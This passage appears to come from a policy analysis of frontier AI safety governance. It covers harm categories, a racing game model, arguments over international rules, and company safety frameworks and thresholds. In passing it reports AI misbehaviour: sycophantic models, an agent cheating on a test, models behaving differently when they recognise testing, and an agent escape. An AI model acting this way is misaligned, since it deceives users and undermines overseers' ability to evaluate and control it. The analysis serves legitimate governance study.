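For **systemic harm**, there is plenty of evidence of effects, but most are far from severe in the sense used for frontier safety. The UN panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture. Such capture could be as lasting as any other harm on the list, but it would depend on institutions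 as much as on models, so testing a model could reveal little about it.

### Harms that do not fit neatly

AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes are widespread, but each case usually has a limited number of victims. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another study, warning labels raised viewers' success at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Criminals don't need a frontier model for this, so restricting frontier models would leave most of the problem in place. Criminal law, platform rules and support for victims are more direct responses.

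Many small deceptions can together affect a whole country, even when each message does only minor harm. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, a decision the UN panel calls the first of its kind in European history. The causes remain in dispute, including how far a platform's algorithms amplified one candidate, and the panel does not link the case to a frontier model. Not every case of this kind belongs under frontier safety.

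Cyberattacks can be a frontier safety concern or an ordinary crime. A model that finds software flaws can help a thief rob a small business or a hostile state disable a water supply, and testing the model won't show which of them will use it. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's part in the growth of data theft and ransomware was probably secondary. A workable division is to judge a model by the worst attack it would make feasible and leave ordinary cases to the police and company security teams. Developers cannot solve the problem by refusing every request about hacking, because defenders ask many of the same questions.

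The UN panel recounts testimony to the US Congress from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. She said a companion chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy and, when he disclosed severe distress, had neither suggested professional help nor alerted his guardians. A child's death is as serious as harm to a person can be, but this case belongs to consumer safety and child protection because the harm is not on the scale that defines frontier safety.

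The technical cause, however, is closely related to frontier safety. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences can produce sycophancy, in which a model flatters users and reinforces their existing beliefs. The UN panel lists sycophancy among the main alignment risks, along with deception and loss of control. A chatbot that validates a dangerous idea and an agent that cheats on a test may both result from poorly chosen scores in training. Research on better scoring could help with both, even if different regulators handle the consequences.

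Military AI can cause harms that fit the definition of frontier safety but fall outside the UN panel's mandate, which the General Assembly's resolution restricts to the non-military domain. An AI system that helps to select targets could contribute to mass casualties while working exactly as its operators intend, so neither "misuse" nor "malfunction" describes the harm well. The panel also excludes the military aspects of chemical and biological risks, and the evidence gap it reports on such weapons covers only non-state actors. Its assessment therefore omits some of the most capable potential users, since states may have laboratories and specialists that a lone attacker lacks. The panel excludes these risks because of its mandate, not because it found them to be small.

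### Does the separation neglect present harms?

Critics say that a separate field for severe future harms takes attention from people AI is already hurting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel's focus on loss of control draws attention away from corporate liability. They think a company's liability for its conduct would be reason enough to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe.

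Liability is a good remedy for many harms, but it becomes less effective as harms get larger. A hypothetical company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 5% of it. The UN panel's brief raises this problem, along with the difficulty of proving causation and of deciding what counts as reasonable care. Severity therefore affects which remedies can work. This is a better reason to treat frontier safety separately than any claim that future victims matter more.

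There is some direct evidence on whether attention is fixed. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. One of its examples is California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems during the debate about existential risk.

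Neither result settles the matter for institutions, since a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a small office can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The record of the scientific bodies gives the critics some support. The Safety Report dropped bias and privacy from its second edition. The UN panel's July 2026 report dealt at length with children's rights and discrimination, and that month the panel also listed the environment and child safety as subjects for planned briefs. But its first brief, in September, was on loss of control, in response to a serious incident.

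The two sides compete less over practices that serve both purposes. An incident-reporting system can record a chatbot's harmful advice as well as an agent's escape. Outside testers with proper access to a model can check how it responds to a suicidal teenager and to a request for help with a pathogen. Monitoring after release can detect both kinds of failure if someone decides to look for both. Other measures, such as protecting model weights from theft or auditing hiring systems for bias, serve only one purpose. The critics' concern is most relevant to these measures because they draw on separate skills and budgets.

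## The argument for international attention, premise by premise

A harm can be severe without being an international concern. A collapsing dam can kill thousands of people, yet countries mostly inspect their own dams. The argument for treating frontier AI differently has six premises:

1. Frontier models could cause or enable severe harm.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Developers and their home states do not bear its full cost and compete with one another, so they protect too little.
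4. No single company or state sees enough to judge the risk.
5. Waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late.
6. International bodies can supply something that states cannot.

"International attention" could mean anything from a yearly scientific report to binding rules enforced by inspectors. Each premise has a weaker and a stronger version, and someone who accepts only the weaker versions has reason to support the report but not the binding rules.

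### Severe harm that crosses borders

The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for cyberattacks and weaker for biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies still added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Sceptics reply that much has to happen before a dangerous ability causes a disaster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities does. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

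Many of these bottlenecks apply only to people who follow the rules. Someone attacking a hospital's computers doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust, but someone making a pathogen still needs a laboratory and practical skill. The bottlenecks therefore reduce the likely danger from biological misuse more than from cyberattacks, though severe harm remains possible from both.

The best evidence for premise 2 is that much of the world relies on the same few systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin services in health, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can reach every service built on it. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

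Ordinary software is just as widely shared. According to the UN panel, a frontier model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program used worldwide. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting it. A model also produced reliable attacks on the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers. Whoever finds such a flaw first can exploit it in any country.

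But a threat can cross borders without needing an international remedy. Computer viruses have crossed borders for decades, and countries deal with them largely by repairing their own machines. The stronger version of premise 2 is that countries cannot protect themselves adequately by acting alone. This is plausible for an engineered pandemic, since an outbreak that one country fails to prevent can reach all the others. It is only partly true of cyberattacks, which are the harm with the best evidence and the one that countries can do most about by themselves.

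### Why states might protect too little

A company that makes a dangerous product doesn't pay for all the damage the product causes, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure and add that competition makes it worse, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

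A small example shows when this leads to a bad result. Suppose countries A and B each host a leading developer. Each government either requires precautions, such as longer testing, or lets its developer race ahead. All the numbers are invented:

- AI brings each country a benefit of 10 a year.
- Precautions cost the country that requires them 3, mostly through delay.
- Each country that races adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost each country 100. One country's racing therefore costs both countries an expected 2 each.

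| | B requires precautions | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires precautions** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 5, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by racing and 7 by being careful. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 6 each, although each would have got 7 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because A saves 3 by racing and loses only 2, while B loses the other 2.

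More generally, let c be the cost of precautions and d the expected loss that one country's racing imposes on each country. The dilemma occurs when

d < c < 2d

The result depends on several assumptions, and the first is that a disaster doesn't hurt the home country too much. If the harm to each country were 200 instead of 100, d would be 4, and A would take precautions for its own sake whatever B did. This is a serious problem for premise 3, because the case for outside rules gets weaker as the disaster gets worse. The United States, for example, would suffer terribly in an engineered pandemic, so it has strong reason to prevent one without being asked.

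Competition can bring the dilemma back. Suppose a country racing alone also takes an amount r from its careful rival, in market share or military advantage. A country then races whenever d < c + r. With d = 4, c = 3 and r = 2, both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 7 if both were careful. For the worst disasters, premise 3 therefore depends mainly on rivalry, because countries without rivals would have enough at stake at home to take precautions.

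The example also assumes that both governments know the risk. If they believe that racing adds only half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, they will estimate d at 0.5. Precautions would then look like a waste of money even if both countries took them, and neither government would want an agreement. Better estimates, shared by both governments, could change their decisions without a treaty.

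Finally, the countries in this model choose only once, while real governments choose again every year. A can therefore threaten to race every year from then on if B races. Racing would then gain B 1 this year but lose it 1 in every later year, so B should stay careful if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one of them expects to win a permanent lead.

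Governments and companies behave somewhat as the example predicts. President Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) mentions that several American AI leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown. Companies willing to slow down only if their rivals did too would want this, though they might also like rules that hold back their competitors.

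However, leading developers have voluntarily adopted some common safety measures. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about how well these work in the long term. The incentive to protect too little is well documented, but nobody has measured how large the shortfall is.

### Seeing enough, and seeing it in time

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and outsiders cannot check it by building the same models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The UN panel says that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up.

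Companies also overlook some risks. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Its example is a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money services in local languages. A test team in San Francisco might never think of it, while a regulator in Nairobi might recognise it at once but have no access to the model.

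Premise 4 is much less convincing for the US government. The three leading developers are American companies, so Congress could require them to hand over their test results, which would be quicker than negotiating through an international body. But Washington would still know little about Chinese laboratories, and other governments would have to rely on what it told them about American ones. Pooling evidence also helps only if the evidence is reliable. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading, and governments that share misleading results could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

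Premise 5 concerns what both scientific reviews call the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues say that governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data. The UN panel puts more weight on timing, saying that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act on it.

Some evidence arrives late because problems appear only after release. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change.

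Lawmaking adds further delay. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend continues and a law takes three years to pass, the length will grow by a factor of between

2^(36/7) ≈ 35 and 2^(36/4) = 512

before the law takes effect. Legislators would be writing rules for systems very different from those they had studied.

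The same arithmetic can also support waiting, since rules written today may soon be out of date, as legal thresholds based on training compute already show. The evidence dilemma alone therefore doesn't favour action over delay.

Early action can be the better choice when its mistakes are easier to undo than the mistakes of waiting. For example, governments can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Governments can also start with measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, safety testing and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. Premise 5 strongly supports gathering evidence early. Anyone who wants to restrict development on the same grounds also has to show that a mistaken restriction would do less harm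 than a late one.

### What an international body could add

Countries acting separately can end up with incompatible standards, and companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Bengio and colleagues say both problems are harder to solve without international coordination. A shared body could also give rival governments a single account of the evidence, so neither has to rely on the other's.

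Many forums already exist, including the AI summits, standards organisations and the network of government testing institutes. The UN panel considers each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and calls a UN-based platform a promising option for continuous discussion that includes every country. However, the panel is a UN body, and its report "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. The report gives good reasons to think existing forums leave gaps, but it largely assumes that the UN is the right body to fill them.

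One fear is that any global body would be too slow. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that coordination can mean drawn-out negotiations between countries with different priorities. Coordination also limits national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules.

In November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected. Russia had proposed the text, as Алешин (2026) reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, so some of the votes against may reflect distrust of Russia more than doubts about the UN. Still, fewer than half of the countries that recorded a position supported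 the resolution, even though it set no binding rules on developers.

The other fear is capture, where an international body comes under the control of the companies or states it is supposed to oversee. The body would need developers' data and probably some of their former staff, and the largest states could threaten to leave. National regulators face similar pressure, and a government may be especially reluctant to restrain a company it regards as a national champion.

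Slowness and capture both become worse problems as a body gains power. A company has far more reason to influence a decision that could block its next model than to influence a scientific report. Delay also does more damage to an inspectorate, which might have to act within days, than to a scientific review. Both concerns are therefore much stronger objections to binding rules than to shared science.

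### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to controlling the models themselves. They sort responses to AI by whether people take the technology's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. In their view, many AI executives take only the potential seriously, expecting superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption and so concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of the status quo understand the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed.

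Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. It also needs resilience, the ability to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and also want serious reform of institutions.

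Narayanan and Kapoor developed some of these ideas in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the comparison understates how much superintelligent AI would change, and that work on governance and alignment is urgent. The two disagree mainly about whether future systems will face the same obstacles as present ones. Kapoor and colleagues are testing part of this question. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, and they see a growing gap between work that a computer can check, such as code, and open-ended work.

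Resilience is a strong response to cyberattacks, since defenders can find and repair flaws with the same models that attackers use. The short lag between closed and open-weight models also supports the claim that dangerous abilities will spread. But building defences takes time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. If the richest country is falling behind, poorer ones will probably struggle more. It is also unclear what recovery from an irreversible loss of control would involve.

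This position still leaves room for international attention. Countries could share software flaws, train one another's specialists or fund defences where they are weakest. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warnings of AI systems automating AI research, which would require good measurement. If they are right, an international body should spend less effort deciding who may build a model and more preparing countries for models that already exist.

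### Washington's preference for national control

The US government rejects global governance of AI but not all cooperation. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration wanted countries to pursue it through partnerships among free-market economies. According to Xinhua, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that its Department of Justice would watch the technology.

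He repeated his opposition in November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management. His objection therefore seems to be about who should manage them. At talks in the city, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within a UN framework.

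There is a reasonable case for the American position. The United States has the most expertise and the most direct authority over the leading companies, and it would give up the most by slowing down. A national regulator can also change a bad rule faster than 193 governments can. But the fear of losing to China is an example of the rivalry in premise 3. If both governments would be better off being careful, but each races because the other might, national control does not solve the problem.

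Leaving safety to companies also raises a difficulty when their liability is limited. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Limited liability may attract investment, but it reduces the share of any damage that a company must pay for. In the payoff example, this would be like lowering the decision-maker's loss while leaving the total loss unchanged.

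### Who would write the rules

Many developing countries worry that the few states with most of the world's computing power would write the rules for everyone else. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns…* (2026) reported that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and that the United States alone controls about three-quarters.

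The sum is right, but it leaves out smaller AI clusters and any that governments or companies have kept secret. The UN panel says that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters was located in the United States in 2025, with 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. These figures count clusters by location, regardless of who owns them, so a foreign company's cluster in Texas counts as American.

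The United States and China also dominate the production of notable AI models, though China is much closer to the United States on this measure than in computing power. The UN panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, so the two countries produced 88% of the total. A few other places have leverage through the supply chain. ASML in Europe and TSMC in East Asia each dominate an essential step in making advanced chips.

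Most countries have neither models nor chips to bargain with. The UN panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were not taking part in major discussions of AI governance. Far more governments attended the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, after that estimate was made, but attending does not give a government the ability to test a model.

These governments raised different objections at the UN in September 2026. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every state should have the chance to shape the rules, and South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in them. Both wanted more international governance and a larger part in it. Nigeria's vice president, by contrast, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan took calls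 to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

Restrictions on a model also affect the people who cannot use it, even if, as supporters of frontier rules can argue, the rules would directly bind only a handful of companies and most developing countries have none of them. In 2026, developers limited their strongest hacking models to selected organisations so that defenders could repair software first. The UN panel links that case to the uneven distribution of AI capabilities across the world economy. A bank or hospital outside the chosen group faced the same flaws without the best tool for finding them. Companies decided who got access, and an excluded country had no international body to appeal to.

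Including more countries in the negotiations would only partly solve this. The UN can approve a text over American and European objections, as it did in November, but it cannot make American companies comply. The leading states could enforce rules they wrote alone, but other countries would have little reason to regard those rules as fair.

### How much each premise has to prove

Shared science means that countries pool evidence, agree on how to measure danger and publish what they find. Binding rules would oblige them to restrict what their developers do. The case for binding rules requires a stronger version of every premise than the case for shared science does.

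| Premise | Enough for shared science | Needed for binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe harm | It is possible | It is likely enough to justify the cost of the rules |
| 2. Borders | Evidence from one country is useful in another | Countries cannot protect themselves adequately alone |
| 3. Too little protection | Not needed | Rivalry or unpaid costs lead states to do too little, and an agreement would leave them better off |
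| 4. Limited sight | Governments would learn more by pooling evidence | Outsiders could see enough to detect cheating |
| 5. Timing | Evidence gathering should start now | A late rule would do more damage than a mistaken one |
| 6. International bodies | They can combine evidence from many countries | They can persuade the leading states to join and comply |

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, with the modest version of premise 6, make a good case for shared science. The case for binding rules depends most on premise 3, because states that already had enough reason to protect everyone would do so without a binding agreement. That case also needs the strong version of premise 6, which the American refusal currently undermines.

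An agreement among a few countries could also meet those conditions, without a global body. In the payoff example, an agreement between A and B improves both their results even if a third country keeps racing, as long as that country is too far behind to take their markets. The United States and China could in principle make such a deal, which would leave Barbados and South Africa under the sort of arrangement they objected to in September.

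## Safety frameworks: thresholds and promised responses

An agreement on precautions would have to specify what developers must do and when. Many developers have already written such rules for themselves, in documents called safety frameworks. Most other safety practices depend on these frameworks, because they state which things a company will look for in a new model and what it has promised to do if it finds those things.

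### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version of a framework that the company first published in September 2023. Its plan for chemical and biological weapons that specialists already know how to make shows the usual steps:

1. Choose a harm. Here it is an attack with a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
2. Describe how a model could contribute. Someone without specialist training might get the missing help from an ordinary account, or from a stolen copy of the model's weights.
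3. Set a capability threshold. Anthropic places it where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon.
4. Test the model. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, because the most accurate tests kept changing.
5. Fix the protections. For models past this threshold, Anthropic promises filters that screen for dangerous conversations, extra checks on trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft.
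6. Say who decides, and what happens if the protections are not ready. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Until February 2026 the company promised to pause if it could not protect a model adequately. It now makes that promise only under certain conditions.

Tests are often inconclusive, and companies then sometimes act as if the model had crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework.

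### Why companies measure capability instead of risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm times its severity. Risk is what people care about, but it is much harder to estimate than capability.

Suppose a company wants its model to add no more than 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks (all figures here are invented). It would have to calculate:

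expected deaths = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per successful attack

With 10 attempts, an added chance of 0.01% and 100,000 deaths per attack, the estimate is 100 deaths, which is at the limit. With 1,000 attempts, an added chance of 1% and the same number of deaths per attack, it is one million. So few attacks have happened that nobody knows which inputs are more accurate, and two careful analysts could disagree by a factor of 10,000.

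Now suppose the company asks 400 novices to attempt a harmless substitute task, half of them with the model's help. With the model, 30% succeed, compared with 10% without it. The model has therefore raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. If the company has set its threshold at a 10-point increase, it can be fairly sure that the model exceeds the threshold.

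This result doesn't account for how many people would try an attack or how well the safeguards would stop them. The same model is less dangerous when 50 vetted laboratories use it than when 50 million anonymous users do. Whoever set the threshold at 10 points also made a judgment about risk, but probably didn't record it.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which estimates the danger that remains after protections and explains whether the benefits justify it. These estimates still depend heavily on judgment, but outsiders can see some of the reasoning.

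### The promises made in Seoul

Safety frameworks became a joint promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Longterm Wiki counts 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025. In the text that the UK government published, the signatories promised to:

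- publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025
- assess those risks before and during a model's release
- define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model at all if they could not keep it below that level
- have people inside and outside the company attack their systems to find weaknesses
- protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws

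The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and companies have only partly kept it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. If 12 was the full number, at least four signatories had not published one nine months after the deadline. METR's list of twelve includes no Chinese company, although Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed in Seoul.

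The number of frameworks is a weaker measure of voluntary commitment now that the law requires some of them. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its original framework as the basis for its decisions (OpenAI, 2026).

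There is less evidence about the other promises. The *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes implementation as mixed and the commitments as hard to verify from outside. An earlier promise gives some reason for doubt. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

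The promise to stop at intolerable risk is especially hard to judge because each company decides what is intolerable. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* records that 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The leading companies still use their own thresholds.

### Four frameworks on the same danger

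AI research is a useful subject for comparing frameworks because a model that speeds up work on its successors could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers this risk under "AI self-improvement". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) applies to the company's newest model. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025.

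| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | More security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025: "High" | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
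| OpenAI, April 2025: "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate protections |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team working to improve AI | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
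| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk from uncontrolled AI research | Tighter controls past the yellow line, suspension past the red |

The same speedup could cross one of these thresholds but not another. Suppose AI tools triple a developer's rate of progress for a year, measured against the same baseline under every framework. The developer would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires a fivefold gain. Google's threshold has no number, so Google's staff would have to decide whether a threefold gain is "substantial".

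OpenAI promises a stronger response than Anthropic, but at a much higher level of acceleration. A government that wanted a common rule could not simply combine the strictest parts of each framework, because OpenAI agreed to halt only at the level it chose. The Shanghai framework's two lines are a possible compromise. The first, the yellow line, is an early warning that requires extra care, and the second is a limit that requires a stop. In the first assessment under that framework, in July 2025, none of the tested models passed the yellow line for AI research.

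### How Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It made the disclosure in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater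 acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use three times more compute each year and their algorithms become three times more efficient, the combined gain is

3 × 3 = 9 times a year

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times a year

This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

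The company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both positions can be correct, because the assessment covered only that model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

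One good reason to act on expectations is that by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the expected size of the acceleration or its date.

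#### What the policy required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy commits it to:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- collect records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders in its reward programmes
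- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one external reviewer

Some of this work had begun before the announcement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met a goal for testing its own safeguards, using an automated system that searches for weaknesses in its biological weapons filters.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause one, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

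Anthropic would have to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence would be hard to find with OpenAI and Google so close. The second is when every competitor with a comparably capable model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

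Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. It is unclear whether any current model qualifies if the company has met the threshold only because of what it expects from later models. Acting on expectations was meant to start precautions earlier, but this wording could delay the external review.

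#### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps that he described as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

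Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). If each new model normally takes 90 days and depends entirely on the one before it, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and reduce the pace by about 13%. Staff would have more time to examine each model, but the wait would offset only a small part of a doubling of the pace.

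The company also postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. News reports differ on what it delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

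### Vague terms and moving thresholds

Critics object that frameworks leave companies too much room to interpret their own promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this complaint about the 2025 revision. Its author welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

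Companies reply that precise rules can go wrong too. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin, so that a model could not develop a dangerous ability between tests. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. It replaced both rules with looser ones, arguing that the science was not yet good enough to estimate the margin confidently.

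This is a reasonable defence of flexible tests, since a precise number has little value if nobody can measure it. It is weaker as a defence of flexible responses, because a company that cannot say exactly when a model becomes dangerous can still say exactly what it will do once it decides a model is dangerous.

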